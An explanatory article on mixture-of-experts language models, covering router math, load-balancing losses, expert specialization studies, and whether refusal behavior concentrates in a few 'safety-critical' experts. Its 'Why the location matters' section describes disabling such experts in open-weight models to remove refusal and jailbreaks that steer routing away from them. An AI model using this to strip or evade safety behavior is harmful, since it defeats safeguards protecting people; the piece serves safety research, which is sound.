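# How router training affects whether alignment behaviors concentrate in a few experts of mixture-of-experts models

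## What are experts and routers, and what would it mean for alignment to sit in a few of them?

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a neural network in which some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned component, called the router, picks a few of them to process each piece of input. Many large language models use this design because it lets a developer store a great deal in the network without running all of it on every word. Developers also train these models in how to behave, for instance to refuse a request for help with building a bomb. The weights that produce this refusal (weights are the numbers that training adjusts) might sit in a handful of experts or be spread across the network, and how the developer trained the router might affect which.

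### The layer and its formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Internally each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, that travels through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most modern language models, a layer has two stages. Attention brings in information from the earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector on its own. The usual way to build an MoE model, as *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes it, is to leave attention alone and put N smaller feed-forward networks in the place of the single one. These are the experts. (A model without them is "dense": all its weights work on every token.)

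For a token with vector x, the router gives each expert a score, normally by multiplying x by a learned matrix. Top-k routing, the de facto standard, runs the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others. The layer then adds up what the chosen experts produce:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts i

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its routing weight. A softmax turns the scores into routing weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

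In a layer with four experts and k = 2, a token might get scores of 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.0. The exponentials are 2.72, 0.37, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 11.48, so the softmax gives 0.24, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.09. Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores, so only they run, and the output is y = 0.64 E₃(x) + 0.24 E₁(x). The two routing weights add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the softmax covered all four experts. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, define the layer this way for their open model of the same name. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, applies the softmax only to the selected scores, so the same experts would run, but with weights of 0.73 for expert 3 and 0.27 for expert 1.

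The cut-off is abrupt. If a slightly different wording of the prompt raised expert 4's score from 0.0 to 1.1, expert 4 would process the token instead of expert 1.

Real models have far more experts than four. OLMoE has 64 in each of its 16 layers, or 1,024 in all, and each expert belongs to only one layer, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. The model runs 8 experts per layer, so a token uses about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters. The models in Li's survey range from Mixtral 8×7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts per layer, to Kimi K2, which runs 8 of 384. The share of a layer that "a few experts" represents therefore depends on the model. Two experts are a quarter of those in a Mixtral layer and about half a percent of those in a Kimi K2 layer.

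The router learns along with the rest of the model, but from limited information. In the example above, training adjusts experts 1 and 3 according to how well the model predicted the next token. Experts 2 and 4 get no correction from that token, and training doesn't show whether they would have done better. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in top-k training generally, the language-modeling loss, which penalizes poor predictions, scores only the route the token took. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally and depends only on aggregate use. Some designs also include a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router.

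### How a model comes to refuse

A model acquires its behavior in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. OLMoE, for example, was pretrained on about 5.1 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions or decline them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training it with the same objective on example prompts paired with good answers.

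Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic version, RLHF, in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMoE was trained with SFT, then with DPO on 60,800 examples. "Safety training" can mean either stage, if its examples aim at safe behavior.

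Developers don't have to adjust every weight when they fine-tune a model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices instead. For the language model GPT-3, this reduces the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. In an MoE model, developers must also choose where to add these matrices, and that choice determines which experts training can change. For example, adding them only to the attention stage leaves every expert's weights unchanged.

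A model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks, and researchers usually report refusal as the share of harmful prompts the model declines. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around refusal and obtain the harmful content.

One piece of mathematics comes up repeatedly in this field. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

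D(P‖Q) = Σ P(j) log( P(j) / Q(j) ), summed over the possible outcomes j

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a router used to split its probability evenly between two experts and, after fine-tuning, splits it 90 to 10. The divergence of the new split from the old is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The order matters, since the divergence of the old split from the new is about 0.51. RLHF uses the same quantity to penalize the model's answers for straying too far from those of the model before reinforcement learning.

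### Three things "in a few experts" can mean

Someone who says that a model's safety sits in a few experts may have any of three different measurements in mind.

Routing concentration means that the router selects a few experts much more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones. To measure it, a researcher runs both kinds of prompt through the model and counts how often the router selects each expert. *SAFEx* (2025), a method for finding experts that matter to safety, starts by calculating the share of token positions at which each expert runs. Because this share depends on which prompts are in the sample, the method draws several samples and keeps only the experts that rank near the top in all of them.

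Causal concentration means that disabling a few experts changes the safety behavior much more than disabling others. Establishing this requires intervention, not just counting. *SAFEx* intervenes in a later step by switching off selected experts and measuring refusal again. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) explain the difference using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates statements about what goes together from statements about what would happen under an intervention. They study pruning, the removal of experts to make a model smaller. They set one active expert's output to zero at one token and record how much worse the model predicts the next token.

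Disabling an expert can mean two things. In the four-expert example, setting expert 3's output to zero leaves only 0.24 E₁(x). Removing expert 3 before the router chooses makes the router pick expert 4 in its place. A model could still work well after one of these changes but not the other.

Update concentration means that safety training changed the weights of a few experts much more than the rest of the model. Researchers can measure it by comparing the model's weights before and after the training, without running any prompts.

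The three imaginary models below, with invented numbers, show how these can differ. Each model refuses 95% of harmful requests when intact, and disabling any expert other than expert 1 leaves refusal close to 95%.

| Model | Tokens that reach expert 1 (harmful / harmless prompts) | Refusal with expert 1 disabled | Weight change from safety training (expert 1 / rest of the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
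| A | 90% / 30% | 94% | 1% / 1% |
| B | 50% / 50% | 40% | 1% / 1% |
| C | 50% / 50% | 94% | 6% / 1% |

Model A has only routing concentration. Perhaps expert 1 handles chemical vocabulary, which is common in the harmful prompts, and the decision to refuse is computed elsewhere. Model B has only causal concentration. Expert 1 runs as often on recipes as on requests for poison, but its output on the poison requests makes the model refuse. Safety training may have changed expert 1 only slightly, if pretraining had already built most of the mechanism for refusing. In model C, safety training changed expert 1 far more than anything else, yet the model refuses nearly as well without it. Those changes might have affected the tone of the answers, or other experts might carry the same signal.

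*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a similar gap for facts in language models. It compared where causal tests located a fact with where editing the weights successfully changed it. The causal results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer already explained. Refusals may differ from facts, but this result is a reason not to assume that the place a behavior comes from is also the place where training can best change it.

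Many papers use the term "safety-critical experts", but its meaning depends on the criterion used to identify them. An expert that qualifies by one of the three measures may be ordinary by the other two.

### Why the location matters

If refusal depended on a dozen experts, an engineer would know which experts to check, and could monitor them while the model runs and protect their weights during later training. But someone who wanted to remove refusal could target the same experts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and switching off a dozen experts takes some code and no training. *SAFEx* calls the dependence of safe behavior on particular experts "positional vulnerability".

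A company might cause this loss by accident if fine-tuning a model on its customer-service records overwrites part of what the refusals depend on. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that localization is part of the reason aligned behavior can be brittle under later fine-tuning. MoE models may also be vulnerable to attacks that don't change the weights. The router's input is a vector that depends on all the preceding text, so whoever writes the prompt has some influence over which experts run. A jailbreak could in principle work by steering tokens away from the experts that alignment depends on.

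If alignment behavior is spread across many experts, attackers can't remove it by switching off a few, but researchers also have no small set of experts to inspect. Spreading the behavior out doesn't necessarily make it robust, since people also jailbreak dense models, which have no experts to switch off.

Each of the three measures matters for a different purpose. Causal concentration helps an attacker who disables experts. A monitor that raises an alarm when certain experts run needs routing concentration, so it would fail on model B. Someone who hopes to repair a damaged model by restoring a few experts' weights from a backup relies on update concentration, and also assumes that the weights that changed most are the ones that most affect the model's behavior.

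Nearly all the evidence concerns refusal, partly because refusals are easy to count, but alignment covers more than refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against people's intentions, values or norms. It lists sycophancy (flattering or validating users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information) and deception as separate entries. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users. There is also little reason to expect refusal and flattery to sit in the same experts. Harmful requests tend to have recognizable subjects, which a router might well separate from others, whereas flattery can occur in a conversation about anything.

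### From router training to the location of safety

Router training may determine where safety behaviors end up because it affects specialization, which is how much the choice of experts depends on the kind of input. A routed expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, so specialization affects which experts safety training changes.

A simple calculation shows why the second link is plausible. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, 8 of them active per token, and a safety-training example is 400 tokens long. If the router spreads the resulting 3,200 expert runs evenly, each expert processes 50 tokens and receives a little of the correction. If the router sends the whole example to the same 8 experts, each of those processes all 400 tokens, and the other 56 are not trained on it. With the same safety data, the correction would then be spread across all 64 experts in one model and concentrated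 in 8 in the other.

The link could also fail. Attention and any shared experts learn from every token, and most of the change might occur there. Refusals are made of ordinary words, which the router may send to the same experts as usual, even when the request is alarming. Fine-tuning can also alter the router as well as the experts, so that the model adapts by sending tokens to different experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) tracks changes in routing and in what the layers compute separately, using KL divergence for the first and a comparison of layer outputs for the second.

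A proper test would train several models that differ only in one router setting, see what their experts specialize in, give them all the same safety training, and then take the three measurements. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how router settings affect specialization. The evidence so far on how specialization affects the concentration of alignment behaviors comes from comparing models that differ in size, data and safety training as well as in their routers. Any of those other differences could explain why refusal looks more concentrated in one model than in another.

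## What do experts specialize in?

The experts in trained models seldom divide labor by subject, with one sub-network for law and another for medicine, as the word "expert" suggests. Researchers have found experts that specialize in punctuation or in families of words, and a few that specialize in kinds of document. Some have also found that the same small group of experts runs whatever the subject. Refusal is a response to a kind of request, so whether experts can specialize in it depends on what routers respond to.

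### Words before subjects

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, traced tokens by hand through a model with 32 experts in each MoE layer. The model's encoder read text with some stretches blanked out, and its decoder wrote the missing stretches. In every MoE layer of the encoder, at least one expert mostly processed sentinel tokens, which mark the blanks. Other experts took mainly punctuation, verbs, proper names, numbers, or words like "the" and "and". Zoph and colleagues selected these experts as clear cases, but many others had no pattern they could name.

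The decoder's experts specialized much less than the encoder's, although both halves of the model had the same number of experts. Zoph and colleagues measured how widely the router spread the sentinel tokens, using entropy, which is 0 when all of them go to one expert and about 3.5 when they spread evenly over 32. The encoder layers scored between 1.2 and 2.2, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 3 to 9 experts. Every decoder layer scored 3.4, equivalent to about 30. They suspect that the decoder's text was too uniform for specialization to develop, but they didn't test this.

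They also trained a multilingual version and found no experts for individual languages such as French or Japanese. One expert, for example, took both "for" and the French "pour". Their explanation is that the load-balancing loss penalized unequal use of the experts within groups of two to four sequences. Groups that small contain only a few languages, so language-specific experts would have been used unequally.

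Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, tested whether the experts in Mixtral 8×7B specialize by subject. They ran documents from the Pile, a public collection of text with labeled sources, and counted how often each of the 8 experts ran in the first layer, a middle layer and the last. Scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers gave almost the same counts. Only a set of synthetic math problems gave slightly different ones. The choice of expert did follow syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and indentation always did.

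In the middle layer, consecutive tokens also had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the source, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. In the first layer, the rate was close to chance. Neighboring words usually differ in part of speech, so routing in the middle layer probably depended on something broader than syntax, even though expert counts looked similar across subjects.

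*OpenMoE* (2024) drew the stronger conclusion from its own open models that the router picks experts by the identity of the token, largely regardless of the surrounding text. It called this "context-independent specialization". For example, the word "bank" would go to the same experts in a story about a river and in a loan contract. If all MoE models worked this way, refusal could hardly have its own experts, because harmful requests consist mostly of the same words as harmless ones.

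### Domains and vocabulary in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues measured specialization by subject and by word in the same model. Their domain specialization, for an expert E and a domain D, is a simple share:

domain specialization = tokens from D that E processes / all tokens from D

OLMoE activates 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so even routing would send 12.5% of tokens to each expert. On arXiv papers, one expert in the first layer received close to 100% of tokens, and many others were well above or below 12.5% on particular domains. Usage was much more even on C4, a general web crawl. In Mixtral, every expert was near its even share of 25% by the same measure, which agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found.

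Vocabulary specialization measures how often a given token, rather than text from a given domain, is routed to a particular expert. In layer 7, counting only each token's top-scoring expert, one expert received "Jesus" 98% of the time and "Holy" 80%. Another received "daughter" (78%) and "father" (72%), and a third "Iraq" (95%) and "Egypt" (86%). The expert that received family words was also among the three most active in that layer on books, which mention relatives more often than code does, so some apparent domain specialization is vocabulary specialization. In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the one it had just read, so a model may use different experts there when it is about to write "Sorry" than when it is about to write "Sure".

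Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts specialize less than OLMoE's because of how Mixtral was initialized. Its developers probably made it by upcycling, which means copying a trained dense model's feed-forward network into every expert and training further, so all eight experts started out alike. But Mixtral also has fewer, larger experts than OLMoE, and comparing the two models can't separate the effect of initialization from that of expert size and number.

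OLMoE's routing also settled early in pretraining, which comes before safety training. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the expert choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The match reached about 80% at 40% of pretraining.

Nearly every arXiv token goes to the first-layer expert, but most of the tokens that expert processes come from other sources. ArXiv papers made up 21 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's pretraining data, or about 0.5%. If the expert processed an even share of all those tokens, 12.5%, then arXiv accounted for at most about 4% of the tokens it processed.

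### What else an expert does

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined the rest of that work using sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a token's vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to correspond to something a person can recognize, such as names of diseases. For each expert, they took the 20 features that contributed most to its selection and had a language model describe each feature. They then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

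An expert's features are somewhat related, but they cover many different subjects. An expert with a single subject would have its 20 features in one cluster, while features drawn at random would fall into about 16.6. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C code and to spices and herbs.

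Lasy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, so training favors an expert that handles spices and C code over one that handles spices and vegetables. A balancing loss applied to a small batch on one or two subjects also pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. They did not train models to test either explanation.

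They also repeated Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. For each expert and source they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule,

P(source | expert) / P(source) = P(expert | source) / P(expert)

The right-hand side is OLMoE's domain specialization divided by how often the expert runs overall, so the two studies can be compared on one scale. OLMoE's arXiv expert would score about 8, again assuming it runs on an even share of tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, most pairs scored near or below 1, but a few experts scored much higher on GitHub or arXiv.

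### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Illusion of Specialization*, arguing that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates the computation in every domain. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains such as physics, humanities and law. They ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the routing weight of every expert in each layer at the last token of the question. They then averaged each expert's weights over a domain to get its score for that domain.

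The top experts for two domains had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, where each set has eight experts, this means that two domains shared between seven and eight experts on average, compared with one for two random sets. The lowest similarity between any two domains was 0.53, in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

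The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, describes how unevenly the routing weight is divided. If expert i has average weight cᵢ and there are E experts,

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2E Σᵢ cᵢ)

The score is 0 when all experts have the same weight and approaches 1 when one expert has all of it. The models scored about 0.90 to 0.95, which seems hard to reconcile with training that pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

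Top-k routing of a single token explains this. If k of the E experts share the token's weight equally and the others get none, only pairs with one expert from each group contribute to the Gini's sum of absolute differences. That sum is 2(E − k), so the Gini is 1 − k/E.

| Model | Experts run, out of those in a layer | Gini if the same k experts always ran with equal weight | Gini reported | Mean Jaccard |
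|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.87 |

The reported values are barely above what one routing decision would produce. They imply that the last token of a question goes to nearly the same k experts every time, which is a much weaker claim than saying that those experts dominate the model.

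Routing can be balanced over a whole text and still have a high Gini at some tokens. For example, suppose a layer has four experts, one active per token, and the text has equal numbers of nouns, verbs, commas and question marks, with each kind of token routed to its own expert. Over the whole text, every expert processes a quarter of the tokens, so the Gini is 0 and the balancing loss is satisfied. At the question marks alone, one expert processes every token, so the Gini is 0.75 and the experts used for physics and law texts overlap perfectly.

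Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject, and at the last token every model has to predict an answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that balancing losses may work against a natural tendency toward centralization. Their statistics can't show this, because they measured one token per question, while balancing applies across all the tokens in a batch.

Wang, Xu and colleagues define the committee more narrowly. They took the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, then kept those that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency. This leaves one to five experts per layer, with up to 70.5% of the routing weight. To check that the committee didn't depend on the multiple-choice format, they repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, with groups of languages as the domains. They again found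 small committees, but often with different members. In 6 of the 14 layers they list for both datasets, the two committees have no expert in common, and they are identical in only one layer. The committee changes with the kind of text, so it is not very permanent, though the larger top-k sets may overlap more.

The words that the committee processes give better support for the idea of a common core. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words like "which", "suppose" and "the" went to committee experts across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. These committee experts resemble the function-word experts in *ST-MoE*.

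Wang, Xu and colleagues also disabled the committee of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2 and to 3% for layer 26, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to well over a third. These experts clearly matter for answering. But the researchers didn't disable other experts that the router uses equally often for comparison, so the experiment doesn't establish that the committee matters more than those experts do.

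### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's arithmetic. A token's hidden state is its vector h at a given layer, and the router computes its scores by multiplying h by a matrix P. For two tokens, the difference in scores is

Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂)

A matrix can stretch a vector only by up to a fixed factor, so if two hidden states are close, their scores must be close too, and the router will tend to pick the same experts for both.

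That bound is loose, because it allows for hidden states that differ in any direction, and in real models most of their variation lies along a limited number of directions. Proposition 1 therefore singles out the r directions that account for most of the hidden states on some body of text. Writing Π for the projection onto those directions and ‖·‖ for size,

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

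The first factor is how strongly the router responds to the main directions, and the second is how far apart the two tokens lie along them. The last term is what the main directions leave out, which is small if they capture nearly everything.

Similar expert use doesn't imply similar hidden states. OLMoE's router turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so two hidden states can differ along at least 1,984 independent directions without any score changing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write in their abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but only sufficiency follows from the mathematics. Even that holds only approximately, because top-k routing has an abrupt cut-off, so a small change in the hidden state can change which experts are chosen. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, the top expert usually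 stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

They tested the idea on five pretrained models with 16 passages of web text, comparing the hidden states and router scores of every pair of tokens in a middle layer. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while tokens with dissimilar hidden states sometimes did too, as the algebra allows. They then compared whole passages, 100 from general web pages and 100 from math pages. Passages with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and a math page and a general page usually had less similar hidden states than two pages of the same kind. This difference is enough to produce specialization by domain, even if the router doesn't recognize mathematics as such.

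From this they conclude that specialization is a property of the representation and not of the routing architecture. The claim about the representation is well supported, but ruling out the routing architecture is too strong. The hidden states and the router learn together, and P determines which differences between tokens affect routing. Their analysis also indicates that a load-balancing loss changes P by making the router ignore whatever the hidden states have in common.

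The geometric account also explains when a token's identity determines its experts. A hidden state starts out encoding little more than the token, and each layer's attention mixes in context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in one about programming. The experts chosen in the two cases were largely the same in the first layer and overlapped less in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts showed the same pattern. Wang et al. attribute *OpenMoE*'s context-independent routing to insufficient training.

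Lasy and colleagues found similar results when they used only the token to predict which experts would run. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 for perfect prediction. In gpt-oss-20b, the score fell from 0.47 in layer 4 to 0.30 in layer 12, then recovered slightly. In a middle-to-late layer of OLMoE, it was 0.56. Token identity thus predicts routing fairly well in OLMoE but poorly in gpt-oss-20b. When they predicted from the features of their sparse autoencoders, which also capture context, the scores were above 0.7 for both models.

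Hidden states explain routing, but that doesn't make routing easy to interpret. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by 60 language models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that did 80% of the work. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same writer. Two solutions to the same problem by the same writer shared considerably more. So the problem's content and the writer's style affect routing about equally. Because all 30 problems are competition math, the comparison doesn't show how much style matters relative to a larger change of subject.

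### Why the studies disagree

Some of these findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found clear domain specialists by counting every token in a document, while Wang, Xu and colleagues found a standing committee by looking at the last token of a question. An expert for family words raises the every-token count on books but doesn't affect the last-token measurement. The clusters that Lasy and colleagues found in OLMoE don't contradict the domain specialists either, because an expert can be essential to arXiv papers even if most of the tokens it processes come from other text.

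Differences between models explain another part of the disagreement over expert specialization. Mixtral's developers found little specialization in its experts, and so did Muennighoff and colleagues when they applied the same measure that revealed specialists in OLMoE.

The amount and kind of text also matter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that studies reporting a common core of experts used short benchmark inputs, under 100 tokens for MMLU. The researchers compared a 411-token exam question with a 2,500-token passage on the history of Wimbledon in gpt-oss-20b. The later layers used almost identical experts for both texts while the model was reading, but the patterns diverged once it began answering the exam question.

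They also removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, using a single hand-written paragraph to choose which to keep. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts, but rose substantially on text that included answers. They suspect that gpt-oss-20b is a special case, since it opens every reply with the same few tokens and its last layers may already be preparing those tokens. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering showed no comparable collapse.

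Prompts alone are therefore not enough to tell which experts a model uses. In another of their tests, pairs of prompts to the model Ling-mini had nearly identical routing, but during the answers the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. The prompts gave no indication of which pairs would diverge.

### What this predicts for refusal

A router can send harmful requests to separate experts only if the hidden states of those requests differ from those of harmless requests along directions that affect the router's scores, and by enough to change which experts are in the top k.

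In early layers, where hidden states mostly encode the words, a request about nerve agents will have different hidden states from a request about pasta, but similar ones to a pharmacology question. Experts that respond to both the nerve agent request and the pharmacology question are chemistry experts more than safety experts. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbor?" begin with the same four words. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so those words go to the same experts in every layer, and the routing can differ only at later tokens. The question mark at the end has a similar hidden state in both requests in early layers, but the two states can diverge in later layers, after attention has added information from the preceding words. If the model has by then begun to represent that it will refuse, the last layers might route on that,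 as OLMoE's do on the next token. Researchers could therefore identify different experts as the ones that respond to harm, depending on whether they measure routing over the prompt, at its last token or during the reply.

Models whose experts specialize less should also have less concentrated routing. Consistent with this, *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that routing differences between harmful and harmless prompts are more diffuse in Mixtral than in OLMoE or gpt-oss, though these models also differ in many other ways.

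Even where such experts exist, they are unlikely to handle only refusal. Harmful requests are a small fraction of what a model reads, so an expert that receives anything close to an even share of the tokens must mostly process other text, as OLMoE's arXiv expert does. Lasy and colleagues point out that when disabling a few experts switches refusal on or off, this shows that those experts take part in refusing, but not that they do nothing else.

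The prediction covers routing concentration only. Causal concentration doesn't require harmful requests to look distinct to the router, as in the imaginary model B.

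## How does load balancing change what experts specialize in?

Without load balancing, a router tends to end up sending almost every token to a few experts. Developers add balancing to prevent this, but it can also keep experts from specializing by subject. Whether it does depends mostly on the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which expert use has to be equal. The scope can range from one sequence (a stretch of training text) to a whole batch of mixed text.

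### Why routers collapse

An expert that scores slightly higher than the others early in training processes more tokens, learns more from them and produces better outputs, so training raises its scores further. Experts that the router skips learn nothing and fall behind. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this feedback to one equation for two experts. Selection raises an expert's score at a rate set by a, and both scores decay toward zero at a rate set by γ. If y is the gap between the two scores and T is the softmax temperature (higher temperatures make the probabilities more even), then

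dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy

The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' probabilities. If a is below 2γT, any gap shrinks to zero and the experts share the tokens equally. Above that threshold, even a tiny gap grows until the router settles on an uneven split. When γ = T = 1, the threshold is 2. At a = 3, the gap settles at about 2.6 and one expert gets 93% of the tokens.

The scores in this equation don't depend on the token, so the equation leaves out most of what a real router does. But Kiselev found a similar threshold in a small trained model with two experts, top-1 routing and a built-in bias toward one expert. Weak balancing penalties changed almost nothing, while stronger ones reduced both the imbalance and the prediction error.

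OLMoE's developers trained a version without a load-balancing loss. In the first MoE layer, the router initially sent every token to a single expert. Later it sent some to a second, but the others remained almost unused. A version with the loss predicted text better after only a few billion training tokens. The developers kept the loss but suspected it might prevent experts from specializing in particular domains.

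*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on sparse MoE layers, tested two balancing losses in several combinations. Models trained with at least one of the losses performed about equally well, and a model trained with neither performed much worse. Developers also balance for speed, because they often place the experts of a large model on different processors, and the other experts then have to wait for the busiest one.

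### The load-balancing loss

The most common load-balancing loss is

L = N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the router's selections that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average routing probability of expert i over the same tokens. Developers multiply the load-balancing loss L by a small weight, 0.01 in OLMoE, and add the result to the language-modeling loss.

The fraction fᵢ shows which experts are overused, but training can't adjust it directly because it is computed from counts, and a slight change in the router's weights usually leaves every count the same. The probability Pᵢ does change smoothly with the router's weights. With the counts held fixed, the slope of L with respect to Pᵢ is N fᵢ, so reducing the probability of a busy expert lowers the loss more than reducing that of an idle one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, training shifts probability from busy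 experts to idle ones.

If one of four experts gets every token with probability 1, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and has an average probability of a quarter, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, which is the minimum as long as each expert's average probability matches its share of tokens. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing is not the global minimum of the loss. For example, suppose a router with two experts gives two of three tokens a 51% probability for expert 1 and 49% for expert 2, and sends the third to expert 2 with certainty. The experts' shares of tokens are then ⅔ and ⅓, their average probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66, and the loss is about 0.89, even though expert 1 gets twice as many tokens.

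### Equal use over which tokens?

Suppose a layer has four experts and top-1 routing, and half of the training sequences are code and half are prose. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4, in equal shares, with probabilities that match the counts. In a code sequence, experts 1 and 2 each have f = P = ½ and the others have 0. The loss for that sequence is

4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½ + 0 + 0) = 2

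Each prose sequence also has a loss of 2, so the average over sequences is 2. Over the whole batch, the same routing gives each expert f = P = ¼, so the loss is 1, which is the minimum.

In a code sequence, the slope N fᵢ is 2 for experts 1 and 2 and 0 for experts 3 and 4, so a balancing loss computed on each sequence pushes code toward the prose experts and works against specialization in code and prose. Over the whole batch, the slope is 1 for every expert, so moving probability between experts doesn't change the loss, and the experts can still specialize.

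This holds beyond the example. For sequences of equal length,

average loss per sequence − loss over the batch = N Σᵢ cov(fᵢ, Pᵢ)

where the covariance measures how much an expert's share and its probability rise and fall together from one sequence to the next. If probabilities match counts, the right-hand side is zero only when every sequence uses the experts in the same proportions. The extra penalty from balancing each sequence is thus a penalty on specialization between sequences.

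The two kinds of balancing differ even more for a rare subject. Suppose a layer runs 8 of 64 experts per token, one sequence in 1,000 is a harmful request whose tokens all go to the same 8 experts, and the other sequences use all 64 evenly. With per-sequence balancing, the harmful sequence has a loss of 8, which raises the average over sequences from 1 to 1.007. With batch-wide balancing, the loss is 1.000007, because those 8 experts are less than 1% busier than the rest over the whole batch. Per-sequence balancing pushes the harmful request's tokens away from those 8 experts about 1,000 times more strongly. Batch-wide balancing allows experts to specialize in harmful requests but doesn't cause them to.

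Few developers set out to balance expert use within each sequence, but they can come close to it unintentionally. They split a large batch across many processors, and each processor computes a balancing loss on its own micro-batch of a few sequences. These losses are then averaged. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, note that most open-source training frameworks computed the loss this way, and that developers often fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain. When they do, balancing over a micro-batch is nearly the same as balancing over a sequence.

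Their remedy requires little communication because the processors share only their counts, one number per expert. Each processor then computes the loss with the shared counts and its own probabilities. The average of these losses exactly equals the loss over the global batch. If there are too few processors to hold the global batch at once, a buffer adds up the counts from successive micro-batches.

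### What happened when the scope was wider

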